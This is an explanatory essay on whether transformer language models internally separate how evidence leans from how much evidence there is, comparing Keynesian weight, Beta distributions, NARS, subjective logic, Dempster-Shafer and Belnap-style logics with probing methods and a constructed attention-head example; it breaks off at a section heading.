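# Whether transformer language models separate belief direction from strength of evidence internally

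## Belief direction, amount of evidence, and how a model's internal states are read

A belief has a direction, meaning the way the evidence leans, and a strength, meaning how well the evidence backs it. A single probability may not show the strength. Suppose someone tosses one coin twice and gets one head, then tosses another coin a hundred times and gets fifty heads. One half is a sensible estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss of either coin, but the second estimate rests on much more evidence. If each coin then lands heads once more, the share of heads rises from 50 to about 67 percent for the first coin, but only to about 50.5 percent for the second. A more cautious forecaster, who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, would move from 50 to 60 percent for the first coin and to about 50.5 percent for the second.

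A transformer language model, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may give a probability near one half both to a claim that nobody has examined and to a claim that two large groups have argued over for decades. The model's internal states may still differ between the two cases, or it may have reduced the evidence to a single number by the time it produces an answer.

For the claim that a coin favours heads, each head is evidence for the claim and each tail is evidence against it. The support count, s, is the number of heads, and the opposition count, r, is the number of tails. Belief direction is the balance between s and r, including how far it leans to one side. The amount of evidence is the total, s + r. A coin that lands heads once in 2 tosses and a coin that lands heads 50 times in 100 have the same even balance, but the second provides more evidence. Strength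 of evidence is a broader term than amount because it also covers quality. For example, ten newspapers that reprint one agency story add less evidence than ten reporters who each investigated for themselves. Roughly, a claim is unknown if it has little evidence, believed if the evidence mostly supports it, refuted if the evidence mostly opposes it, and contested if there is much evidence on both sides.

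### Where the distinction comes from

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence the "weight" of an argument. In his metaphor, weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability measures the difference. New relevant evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* illustrates this with a forecast of a still day, which lowers the probability of wind but increases the weight of the argument. It also cites Jochen Runde's observation that Keynes assumed weight always increases in this way.

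Keynes's version of the two coins uses two urns. One is known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing white is one half for either urn, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the known urn. He added that, as a rule, the more we know about a phenomenon, the less each new experience is likely to change our opinion. He also held that a claim and its denial always have equal weight, since whatever brings one closer to proof brings the other closer to disproof.

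Keynes distinguished weight from precision, because more evidence does not always narrow the range of plausible values. In his example, a quantity may be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and new evidence then rules out 6 and 7. The weight has increased, but the remaining possibilities can be more spread out than before. Keynes also doubted that weight had much practical significance, and he thought two weights could be compared only in restricted cases, most clearly when one body of evidence contains the other and both bear on the same conclusion. Counting s and r avoids this problem of comparison when the pieces of evidence are alike, as coin tosses are, but news reports and scientific papers often are not.

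Seventy years later the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky studied how people handle the two quantities. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, included an early draft of the work. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one particular side three times in five, without knowing which side. They saw samples of spins and estimated the probability that the bias favoured heads. If both sides are equally likely to be the favoured one, Bayes' rule gives the correct log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it):

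log-odds = n × (h − t)/n × log(0.6/0.4)

Griffin and Tversky called the total number of spins, n, the weight of the evidence and (h − t)/n its strength, where h is the number of heads and t the number of tails. Five heads in five spins and nineteen heads in thirty-three both give five more heads than tails, so the correct probability is 0.88 in both cases. The students' median answers were 92.5 percent for the five spins and 60 percent for the thirty-three. Across all the samples, the proportion of heads influenced their answers nearly six times as much as the sample size did, although Bayes' rule gives the two equal influence.

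Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, illustrated the same pattern with a letter of recommendation. People focus on how warm the letter is and pay too little attention to how credible its writer is. They are overconfident when extreme evidence comes from a source with little credibility, and underconfident when moderate evidence comes from a credible one. Griffin and Tversky use "strength" to mean extremeness, which is a matter of direction in the terms set out above, and "weight" to mean roughly the amount and credibility of evidence. A belief can be extreme on very little evidence, so from here on "strength of evidence" never means extremeness.

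The experiment also shows that the amount of evidence affects the correct probability whenever the evidence leans one way, because a small percentage lead in a large sample can amount to a large surplus of evidence for one side. When the evidence balances exactly, the amount has no effect on the probability.

### What there is to read inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

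*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The network predicts the next token entirely from the last layer's hidden state at "in", so by then it must have moved all the relevant information to that position. It converts this hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. To write text, the system picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again.

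The same bottleneck applies to evidence. If a prompt contains ten reports about a claim, spread over several hundred tokens, attention has to carry whatever information is kept from them to the position where the answer begins. That information might be separate tallies of the evidence for and against the claim, a verdict with some measure of how much evidence supports it, or only the verdict.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states, without access to the prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a sentence. In the simplest case, the probe finds a line in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. Researchers call this line a truth direction. Here, "direction" is a geometric term, and a truth direction may or may not track belief direction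 in the sense of s against r.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but not whether the network uses it. To find out, researchers change the hidden states and observe the output. In steering, the most common method, they add a vector to the hidden states, such as one pointing from "false" towards "true", and check whether the model's answers shift. This kind of experiment is much easier on a language model than on a person. Researchers can access every number in the network, and each new conversation starts from the same state, so they can run one model on many versions of a prompt that differ only in the evidence.

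Evidence is usually easy to count only when it is in the prompt. An experimenter who writes three reports for a claim and two against it knows that s is 3 and r is 2. During training, however, the network reads enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts its parameters after each prediction to make the correct next token more probable. Those parameters store what the network has learned about a claim, but usually nobody knows how many documents supported the claim, opposed it or copied one another. The exceptions are models that researchers train from scratch on text they have composed themselves. Results about evidence in a prompt therefore do not automatically apply to what a model has learned in training, since a model could keep track of the amount of evidence in one case but not the other.

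A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the claims are true. For example, 80 percent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80 percent are true. Good calibration does not show whether the model separates belief direction from strength of evidence internally. Someone who says "one half" for many coins that landed heads once in two tosses, and for many that landed heads fifty times in a hundred, can be perfectly calibrated on both groups without keeping any record of which group a coin belongs to.

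### Four tests for separateness

It is reasonable to say that a model keeps direction and strength separate internally if four things are true:

1. Probes can read both from the model's hidden states, including for claims that were not in the probes' training data.
2. Probes can read each of them when the other is held fixed.
3. The wording of the prompt does not explain the readings.
4. The model uses both when it produces its output.

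If a prompt goes from one supporting report to twenty, with none opposed, the amount of evidence rises, but the claim also becomes more probable, so a probe that seems to detect the amount may only be detecting how extreme the belief is. Balanced evidence avoids this problem. An experimenter can increase the number of reports on each side from one to five to fifty, which changes the amount of evidence while keeping the two sides equal on any measure. To vary the direction of belief instead, the experimenter can keep the total at ten reports and change the split from eight for and two against to two for and eight against.

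Wording could confound the results because a prompt with a hundred reports is longer than a prompt with two, and articles on disputed subjects contain words such as "controversial". A probe could detect length or vocabulary while appearing to measure evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar failure from their earlier work. They tested a type of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained, on data without negations, to tell true sentences from false ones. When the test set of common facts included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes received some training on other negated sentences, so the probes had not learned to detect truth in general.

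If the model uses belief direction and amount of evidence separately, editing each should have a different effect. Editing direction should change whether the model calls the claim true or false. When the evidence is balanced, editing the amount should leave the model's probability of answering "true" near one half but change how far one more report moves it, just as one more head moved the estimates for the two coins by different distances. If both edits only made the model more or less inclined to output "true", the supposed reading of amount would be another reading of direction.

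Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting an internal state as belief-like at all. Accuracy requires that readings of the state be mostly correct on settled questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence requires that the readings fit together logically, so that a claim and its negation get opposite readings and a paraphrase gets the same one. Uniformity requires that one method of reading work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires that the model draw on the state to determine its output, as one draws on a belief. All four come in degrees, and they argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, because many other properties, such as being "true and easy to verify online", coincide with truth on any usable set of sentences.

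A model could satisfy all four conditions with a single internal scale from false to true, without recording how much evidence lies behind a reading in the middle. The conditions also adapt well to a candidate reading of the amount of evidence. An accurate reading would follow s + r. A coherent one would stay the same when the claim is negated, since negation only swaps s and r, while the reading of direction would reverse. Keynes made this point about a claim and its denial, and experimenters can use it as a simple check. A uniform reading would work for claims about medicine as well as claims about coins.

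Herrmann and Levinstein set no condition on how a model's beliefs should change over time. They think the methods for studying this are still immature, though they allow that it may be reasonable to demand some stability within a single conversation. Their caution is understandable, but it means their conditions don't cover how firmly a belief holds when new information arrives, which is where the amount of evidence matters most.

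### Whether language models have degrees of belief

All this assumes that language models have degrees of belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find that plausible but regard the evidence as inconclusive. They accept that probes can use hidden states to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. In their view, this shows that the states carry information about truth but not that they are beliefs, because desires that happened to correlate with truth would allow the same predictions. Even a belief-like state might only mark a sentence as true or false, without degrees.

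Other sceptics go further and argue that a system which only predicts the next word cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. This rebuts the sceptics' argument but does not show that language models have beliefs. The four tests for separateness can be run without settling whether hidden states count as beliefs, because they concern what information those states hold and what effect it has.

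The doubts matter more in practice when researchers infer a degree of belief from a model's output. Keeling and Street examine three ways of doing this, including asking the model how confident it is and asking it the same question many times. In the first case, the reported figure is partly a matter of chance, because the system draws its reply at random from the next-token probabilities. In the second, a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials is supposedly about 95 percent confident. That share depends on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities. Keeling and Street think suitable settings can remove this distortion, but they think an explanation is missing for why the spread of answers should reveal a degree of belief at all.

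The remaining method is to ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "Yes". This gives the probability of a token rather than of a claim. "Sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim, so their probabilities have to be added. Some probability goes to irrelevant tokens, which suggests dividing the total for "Yes" by the combined total for "Yes" and "No". But "perhaps", "probably" and "unsure" express attitudes to the claim too, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine, say, a 70 percent probability of "Yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably". Rephrasing the question can also change the numbers. The division is the most troublesome step for separating direction from strength, because it gives a clean measure of which way the model leans only by discarding words like "unsure", where a lack of evidence would be most likely to show.

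## Defining unknown, believed, refuted and contested from counts of evidence

### Thresholds on total and balance

A pair of counts (s, r) fixes both the total amount of evidence and the balance between the two sides. To turn the pair into one of the four states, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough and how lopsided it must be. One workable rule asks for at least six pieces of evidence and a majority of at least three to one:

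- unknown: s + r is less than 6
- believed: s + r is at least 6, and s makes up at least three quarters of it
- refuted: s + r is at least 6, and r makes up at least three quarters of it
- contested: s + r is at least 6, and neither side reaches three quarters

Under this rule (1, 1) is unknown and (8, 8) is contested, although both are evenly balanced.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, supply convenient measures of total and balance. Their method takes a trained prediction model, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of disease, and splits each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs. Contributions that push the prediction up are support, and those that push it down are opposition. With s and r standing for total support and total opposition, they define

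evidence mass: M = s + r

net evidence: N = s − r

direction index: D = (s − r)/(s + r)

conflict: C = 2 × min(s, r)/(s + r)

where min(s, r) is the smaller of the two counts. D runs from −1, when all the evidence is opposed, to 1, when all of it is supportive. C runs from 0 for one-sided evidence to 1 for an even split. A three-to-one majority corresponds to a D of one half in either direction, so a claim is contested if M is at least 6 and C is above one half.

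Conflict adds no information to the direction index, because C = 1 − |D|. The total equals the gap between the two counts plus twice the smaller count, or s + r = |s − r| + 2 × min(s, r), and dividing both sides by s + r gives 1 = |D| + C. Neither C nor D is defined at (0, 0), because s + r is zero. Conflict is 1 at both (1, 1) and (8, 8), so it can identify contested claims only together with mass.

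### What a net score leaves out

Log-odds are a net score. Support raises them and opposition lowers them, so the two cancel. Opoku and Banahene prove that such a score does not determine conflict unless it also determines mass. For example, if the net evidence is 4, the counts of support and opposition could be (4, 0), (6, 2) or (14, 10), with conflict of 0, 1/2 and 5/6 respectively.

For the general case, take any N other than zero and any M at least as large as |N|. Then s = (M + N)/2 and r = (M − N)/2 are both non-negative, their sum is M and their difference is N. (For whole-number counts, M and N must be both odd or both even.) Since |D| = |N|/M, conflict is

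C = 1 − |N|/M

For a fixed nonzero net score N, conflict C rises with mass M, so N alone does not determine C. Cases with the same nonzero N have the same conflict if and only if they have the same mass, since M = |N|/(1 − C). When N = 0, conflict is 1 for every positive mass, so the score determines the conflict but not the amount of evidence.

Opoku and Banahene tested whether the information that a net score loses helps predict a classifier's errors. They simulated 6,000 cases at twelve levels of confidence and repeated the simulation 50 times. Knowing the conflict did not improve the predictions when all cases at a given confidence had the same mass, but it improved them in all 50 repetitions when mass varied and errors depended on conflict.

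On real data, conflict improved the ranking of likely errors on several tasks. The largest gain was on a set of telescope signals, where the area under the curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose by 0.144. In some finance tasks, however, confident predictions with little conflict were riskier, so conflict is not a general measure of unreliability. Its value also depends on how the analyst divides a prediction among its inputs, because different methods give different values of s and r.

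### Schemes that keep the amount of evidence

The standard statistical treatment concerns an unknown rate, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. If every rate is equally likely at the outset, then after s heads and r tails the probabilities of the possible rates follow a Beta distribution, with

mean = (s + 1)/(s + r + 2)

variance = (s + 1)(r + 1)/((s + r + 2)² × (s + r + 3))

The mean is the probability of heads on the next toss, which the cautious forecaster in the two-coin example used. The variance measures how widely the plausible rates are spread, and it depends on both the amount of evidence and how lopsided it is. With balanced evidence, it falls from 0.083 at (0, 0) to 0.050 at (1, 1) and 0.013 at (8, 8). At (8, 0) it is 0.008, lower than at (8, 8), with half as much evidence. A single tail after eight heads raises it from 0.008 to 0.012, which illustrates Keynes's point that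 more evidence does not always bring more precision. The total count can be calculated from the mean and variance together, because s + r = mean × (1 − mean)/variance − 3.

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a reasoning program, stores direction and amount as separate numbers. Its designer, Wang (2013), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, gives each statement a frequency f and a confidence c. With n = s + r,

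f = s/n

c = n/(n + k)

where k is a constant, set to 2 in that version. Confidence indicates how hard it will be for future evidence to change the frequency. In Wang's example, the program learns that about 90 percent of doves fly and that doves are birds. It infers that about 90 percent of birds fly, but with a confidence of only 0.288, because it has looked only at doves. Swans lead it to the same conclusion, so the frequency stays at 0.9 and the confidence rises to 0.447. Penguins, none of which fly, then pull the frequency down to 0.6 but raise the confidence to 0.548, since contrary evidence is still evidence.

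Wang uses the system to argue that a single probability is not enough for revising beliefs. If two people give different probabilities for a claim, merging their opinions requires knowing how much evidence each has and whether their evidence overlaps, and you can't work out either from the probabilities. Wang concludes that the Bayesian approach cannot revise beliefs in general. That conclusion is too strong for the coin, because the Beta distribution contains s and r, and merging two independent sets of tosses only requires adding up the counts. The argument does hold when only the mean is kept.

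Keeping frequency and confidence separate also stops being useful if a later step multiplies them. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, uses this product to compare NARS with a related system. The product equals s/(n + k), where s counts supporting evidence, n counts all evidence and k is a constant. With k = 2, it is 0.5 both for two supporting pieces of evidence with none opposing and for eight supporting with six opposing.

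Subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain opinions, divides one unit among belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, gives formulas equivalent to

b = s/(s + r + 2)

d = r/(s + r + 2)

u = 2/(s + r + 2)

although Jøsang's own letters are the other way round, with r for positive evidence. A base rate, a, is the probability of the claim before any evidence comes in, and the probability afterwards is b + a × u. With a base rate of one half, this equals the Beta mean. Uncertainty also equals one minus the NARS confidence when k is 2. The Beta distribution, NARS and subjective logic therefore carry the same information about s and r, and differ mainly in which aspects are easy to read off. (0, 0) and (8, 8) both have a mean of 0.5, but their uncertainties are 1 and 0.11.

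The 2 in these formulas is the prior weight, W. *Using Subjective Logic to Estimate Uncertainty in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2020) describes 2 as the normal value of W, but Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, do not fix its value. They interpret W as a soft threshold above which there is enough evidence to start forming an opinion. When s + r equals W, uncertainty is one half.

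Škorić and colleagues also present a theorem that derives the formulas, up to the choice of W, from four requirements:

- b and d stand in the same ratio as s and r.
- b, d and u add up to one.
- u is 1 when there is no evidence.
- u approaches 0 as evidence accumulates without limit.

The four requirements are sensible, but other formulas also satisfy them. One alternative sets u = e^−(s + r) and divides the remainder between b and d in proportion to s and r. The match with the Beta distribution is a better reason to prefer the usual formulas.

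### Ignorance, conflict and contradiction

Subjective logic has no separate number for conflict, so a reader has to infer it from substantial belief and disbelief. Dempster–Shafer theory, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, calculates conflict explicitly. It divides one unit of "mass" (a share of belief, unlike the evidence mass M) among "true", "false" and "true or false", where mass on "true or false" represents ignorance.

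Suppose each report puts half its mass on the side it supports and the other half on "true or false", which represents ignorance. Combining reports means multiplying their masses. The product of a mass on "true" and a mass on "false" supports neither possibility and is called conflict mass. With one report on each side, "true", "false", ignorance and conflict each get a quarter of the mass. With eight on each side, conflict makes up 99.2 percent.

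Dempster's rule deletes the conflict mass and scales up the rest until it adds to one. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) contrasts this with its own reasoning system, which reports conflict separately. Dempster's rule still keeps (0, 0) and (8, 8) distinct, with ignorance of 1 and 0.002. Yager's rule instead moves the conflict mass into ignorance, so ignorance at (8, 8) is 0.992 and a contested claim looks almost exactly like an unknown one. *INFOGATHERER* (2026) uses Yager's rule in a system that asks follow-up questions about medical and legal problems, to prevent overconfidence when the evidence conflicts. Yager's rule is reasonable there because the system can respond to either state by asking another question, but it is the wrong rule for telling the states apart.

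Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, objects that under Dempster's rule belief depends on the difference between the numbers of supporting and opposing reports rather than their ratio. If 510 of 1,000 reports support a claim, and each report has the masses above, belief in the claim exceeds 0.999999. As reports accumulate, belief approaches 1 whether 51 percent or 99 percent of them support the claim. This is a serious defect if the question is what share of birds fly. If the claim is a single fact and the reports are independent and equally reliable, a surplus of twenty supporting reports is strong evidence, however many other reports cancel out.

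In the 1970s, the logician Nuel Belnap wanted computers to answer questions from databases that might contain contradictory facts. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a single contradiction could corrupt every answer. Belnap–Dunn logic prevents this by using four truth values. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) explains them by the information a source gives about a statement: only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or neither.

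These values resemble the four states, but they don't reflect the amount of evidence. One report on each side counts as "both", and so do eight. Requiring at least three reports before a side counts would fix that case, but it would also make (60, 15) "both", whereas the three-to-one rule makes it believed. Either is a defensible reading of "much evidence on both sides", so researchers studying contested claims have to specify which one they use.

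*Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, 2020) assigns degrees to Belnap's values. Pure belief, pure disbelief, uncertainty and conflict each receive a share, and the four shares add up to one. Negating a claim swaps belief with disbelief and leaves uncertainty and conflict unchanged. Klein and colleagues also argue that earlier graded schemes, including Jøsang's, implicitly treat all events as independent, so learning about one claim could never affect belief in another.

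*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) sorts evidence by adding the degree of support for a claim to the degree of support for its negation. A sum below 1 indicates that the evidence is incomplete and needs further investigation. A sum above 1 indicates contradictory evidence and suggests that the earlier investigation was faulty. A sum of exactly 1 is the classical case. In terms of Klein and colleagues' four shares, support for the claim is belief plus conflict, and support for its negation is disbelief plus conflict. Because the four shares add up to 1, the sum equals 1 + conflict − uncertainty. The four shares need to be kept separate because equal amounts of conflict and uncertainty cancel out in this sum. If each is one half, the sum is 1, as in the classical case, even though none of the evidence is classical.

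Neutrosophic logic removes the constraint on the sum. In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) give each statement degrees of truth (T), indeterminacy (I) and falsity (F), each between 0 and 1, so the sum can be anything from 0 to 3. "This sentence is false" might get T = 0.8, I = 0.9 and F = 0.7. They call a sum above 1 "hyper-truth" and argue that probabilities cannot express this kind of conflict because they must add up to one.

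Numbers that must add up to one can still distinguish conflict from ignorance, as they do in subjective logic and in Klein and colleagues' four shares. Neutrosophic logic's definition of the triple doesn't specify how to derive the numbers from evidence, so two people with the same reports could assign different triples without either making a mistake.

Hyper-truth, meaning a sum above 1, is a weak sign of conflict. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache acknowledge that very different triples can have the same sum, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). They also state that half of all triples add up to more than 1, but the correct share is five sixths, or about 83 percent, because triples with a sum of at most 1 fill only a sixth of the cube. The 66 percent rate of hyper-truth they found in GPT models' answers is therefore lower than the rate for random triples. They present those answers as declared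 states, not internal variables. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) does apply a neutrosophic reading to internal states.

### Five cases compared

The table uses the same Dempster–Shafer masses as above, and k and the prior weight are both 2. In the Belnap row, a side counts if it has any evidence. One of many possible rules for the neutrosophic triple is T = s/(s + 2), I = 2/(s + r + 2) and F = r/(r + 2).

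| Measure | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (8, 0) | (0, 8) | (8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State under the threshold rule | unknown | unknown | believed | refuted | contested |
| Evidence mass M | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Direction index D | undefined | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Conflict C | undefined | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Beta mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Beta variance | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
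| NARS frequency | undefined | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| NARS confidence | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Subjective logic: b, d, u | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.80, 0, 0.20 | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 |
| Conflict mass before rescaling | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.992 |
| Ignorance, Dempster's rule | 1 | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Ignorance, Yager's rule | 1 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.992 |
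| Belnap value | neither | both | true | false | both |
| Neutrosophic T, I, F | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.11, 0.80 |

Beta variance would be a poor target for a probe trained to read the amount of evidence from a model's hidden states, because it makes (8, 0) look better supported than (8, 8). Ignorance under Dempster's rule puts the two in the right order but is close to zero for both, so the probe would have little difference to learn. The total count, NARS confidence and subjective logic's uncertainty avoid both problems.

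### When the total matters

An ideal reasoner does not always need the total. Suppose a claim is either true or false and starts at even odds. Each source reports correctly with a known probability q, and the sources' errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, each supporting report multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q) and each opposing report divides them by the same amount. The result is

log-odds = (s − r) × log(q/(1 − q))

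which is the formula from Griffin and Tversky's coin experiment, with q in place of 0.6. Only the difference between the counts appears in it. If q is 0.7, the probability of the claim is 0.5 at both (0, 0) and (8, 8), and one more supporting report raises it to 0.7 in both cases. A reasoner who remembered only s − r would get the right probability now and after any further reports.

The total matters when the evidence also bears on something else the reasoner does not know. For a coin of unknown bias, that is the rate of heads, which is why one more head moved the estimates for the two coins by different amounts. After (8, 8), one more head raises the Beta mean only from 0.5 to 0.53.

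The sources' reliability may also be unknown. Suppose all the sources share one reliability, equally likely to be anything from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. A first supporting report raises the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.75. After (8, 8), another supporting report raises it only to 0.59, because an even split among sixteen sources suggests that they are little better than guessing. The total also affects the probability when the evidence is lopsided. The probability is 0.998 at (8, 0) but 0.975 at (12, 4), although the difference between the counts is eight in both cases.

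This depends on the sources sharing the same reliability. If each source's reliability is drawn separately from the same range, and each source reports only once, then earlier reports give no information about how reliable the next source is. The average reliability, 0.75, replaces q, and the total drops out again.

An experiment therefore has to use a task in which the total matters. If the prompt says that each witness is right 70 percent of the time, a model can judge the claim as well as the evidence allows while tracking only s − r, so failing to find the total in its hidden states would not show that it cannot represent the amount of evidence. Coin tosses, or a group of witnesses whose shared reliability is unknown, make a fairer test.

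To write "nobody has studied this" about one claim and "experts disagree" about another, a model has to distinguish (0, 0) from (8, 8), even if both claims have the same probability and new evidence would change both probabilities by the same amount.

### Dependent sources, unequal quality and arbitrary thresholds

The simple counts treat every piece of evidence as independent and equal, so copied reports can distort both the amount of evidence and its direction. If all eight supporting reports in (8, 0) copy one agency story, (1, 0) is a better description, and the claim changes from believed to unknown. If the eight opposing reports in (8, 8) are copies of one another, the pair becomes (8, 1), and the claim changes from contested to believed.

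Škorić and colleagues call this double counting and allow addition only for independent evidence. They define two observations as independent if one does not change the probability of the other. This is too strict for testimony, because two honest witnesses to the same event tend to agree, so hearing one makes the other's account more predictable. Bayes' rule requires only independence given the truth, meaning that the witnesses agree no more often than their accuracy explains.

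When two judgments come from correlated sources, NARS keeps only the one with the higher confidence. This prevents double counting but discards anything new in the other judgment. Statisticians often use a partial correction instead. If the errors of n reports all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the reports count as about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports count as about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total above two.

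Sources also differ in reliability. If each source's reliability q is known, its report contributes log(q/(1 − q)) to the log-odds. A source that is right 90 percent of the time contributes 2.20, and one that is right 60 percent of the time contributes 0.41, so one report from the better source outweighs five from the worse. A source that is wrong more often than right has a negative value, so its support counts as opposition. With these weights, s and r become weighted sums and no longer have to be whole numbers.

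When a source's reliability is itself a matter of opinion, the result can depend on the method of discounting. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and Tuesday, and Alice only partly trusts him. Subjective logic's usual rule multiplies Bob's belief and disbelief by Alice's belief that he is trustworthy. Under this rule, Alice's uncertainty is 0.345 if she discounts each day's opinion and then combines them, but 0.449 if she discounts Bob's combined opinion, although the evidence is the same. Škorić and colleagues multiply the counts of evidence instead, so distrust reduces the amount of evidence without changing its balance, and the order no longer affects the result.

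The thresholds of six pieces of evidence and a three-quarters majority are harder to justify, because they don't follow from the evidence. Six large clinical trials are also stronger evidence than six anecdotes. Under the rule above, (5, 0) is unknown and (6, 0) is believed, although the Beta mean rises only from 0.857 to 0.875. The prior weight is also a choice. Raising it from 2 to 10 increases the uncertainty at (8, 8) from 0.11 to 0.38, but of two claims, the one with more evidence always has the lower uncertainty. Experimenters can avoid most of the arbitrariness by analysing the total and the balance directly and using the names of the four states only for clear cases, such as (0, 0) and (50, 50).

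## How a transformer can add up evidence, and what small trained models do

### Why proportions come more easily than totals

Attention is the only part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, so any total of the evidence in a prompt depends on it. Each layer contains one or more attention heads, which run side by side. A head gives a score to the current token and to every earlier one, then converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

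weight of a token = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the tokens)

The weights are positive and add up to one. Each token also has a vector called its value, and the head outputs the weighted average of these values.

Suppose each supporting report is a single token with value +1, each opposing report is a single token with value −1, and the head attends equally to all of them. The output is (s − r)/(s + r), which is the direction index D. It gives the exact balance of the reports but not their total number, so it is 0 at both (1, 1) and (8, 8), and 0.5 at both (3, 1) and (12, 4).

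*Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (2018) describes the same problem in systems that answer questions about photographs. If a picture contains two cats, attention gives each cat half the weight, so the average is the same vector as for a picture of one cat. Several sets of attention weights, or several rounds of attention, do not help, because each result is again an average.

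To recover the total, the head needs to compare the evidence with something whose quantity doesn't grow as evidence is added. A special start token can serve this purpose, because many language models place exactly one at the beginning of every prompt.

### A constructed example

The following example is constructed for illustration and does not describe a trained model. One head attends equally to a start token and to n evidence tokens, where n = s + r. Each value has two components. On the first, support is +1, opposition is −1 and the start token is 0. On the second, the start token is +1 and all the evidence is 0. Every token gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), so the output is

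((s − r)/(n + 1), 1/(n + 1))

The second component starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence arrives, whichever side it supports. The two components together determine both counts. Dividing 1 by the second component and subtracting 1 gives s + r, and dividing the first component by the second gives s − r.

The threshold rule for the four states also reduces to two comparisons between weighted sums, which the small neural network after the attention step can make easily. There are at least six pieces of evidence if the second component is at most 1/7. Support makes up at least three quarters of the evidence if the first component is at least (1 − second component)/2.

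Normalisation, the rescaling that transformers usually apply to a hidden state before the next component reads it, could undo this. A common version divides the vector by its length, apart from a constant factor. If the vector contains only the two components above, the outputs for (0, 0) and (8, 8) become identical, because they differ only in length. Versions that first subtract the average of the components also make these two outputs identical.

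Adding a third component that always equals 1 solves the problem. Dividing by the length scales all three components by the same factor, so the ratio of the second to the third is still 1/(n + 1). A transformer can easily supply the constant, because it adds the output of attention to the vector already at that position.

| Counts | State | Output | Output divided by its length | With a constant third component, divided by its length |
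|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | unknown | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71, 0.71) |
| (1, 1) | unknown | (0, 0.33) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.32, 0.95) |
| (8, 0) | believed | (0.89, 0.11) | (0.99, 0.12) | (0.66, 0.08, 0.74) |
| (0, 8) | refuted | (−0.89, 0.11) | (−0.99, 0.12) | (−0.66, 0.08, 0.74) |
| (8, 8) | contested | (0, 0.06) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.06, 1.00) |

The example is closely related to subjective logic. If the head gives the start token twice the weight of each piece of evidence, the output becomes ((s − r)/(n + 2), 2/(n + 2)). The first component is then belief minus disbelief, and the second is uncertainty, with the usual prior weight of 2. The Beta mean equals (1 + first component)/2, so a network could forecast the next coin toss correctly while keeping only the first component.

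Real prompts are harder because a report usually takes up many tokens. Earlier layers would have to condense each report into one position, and the head would have to attend only to those positions. If it also attended to filler words, a long-winded report would count as more evidence than a concise one. Attention also gives ten copies of one story ten shares of the weight unless another part of the network detects the copying.

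### How far attention can count

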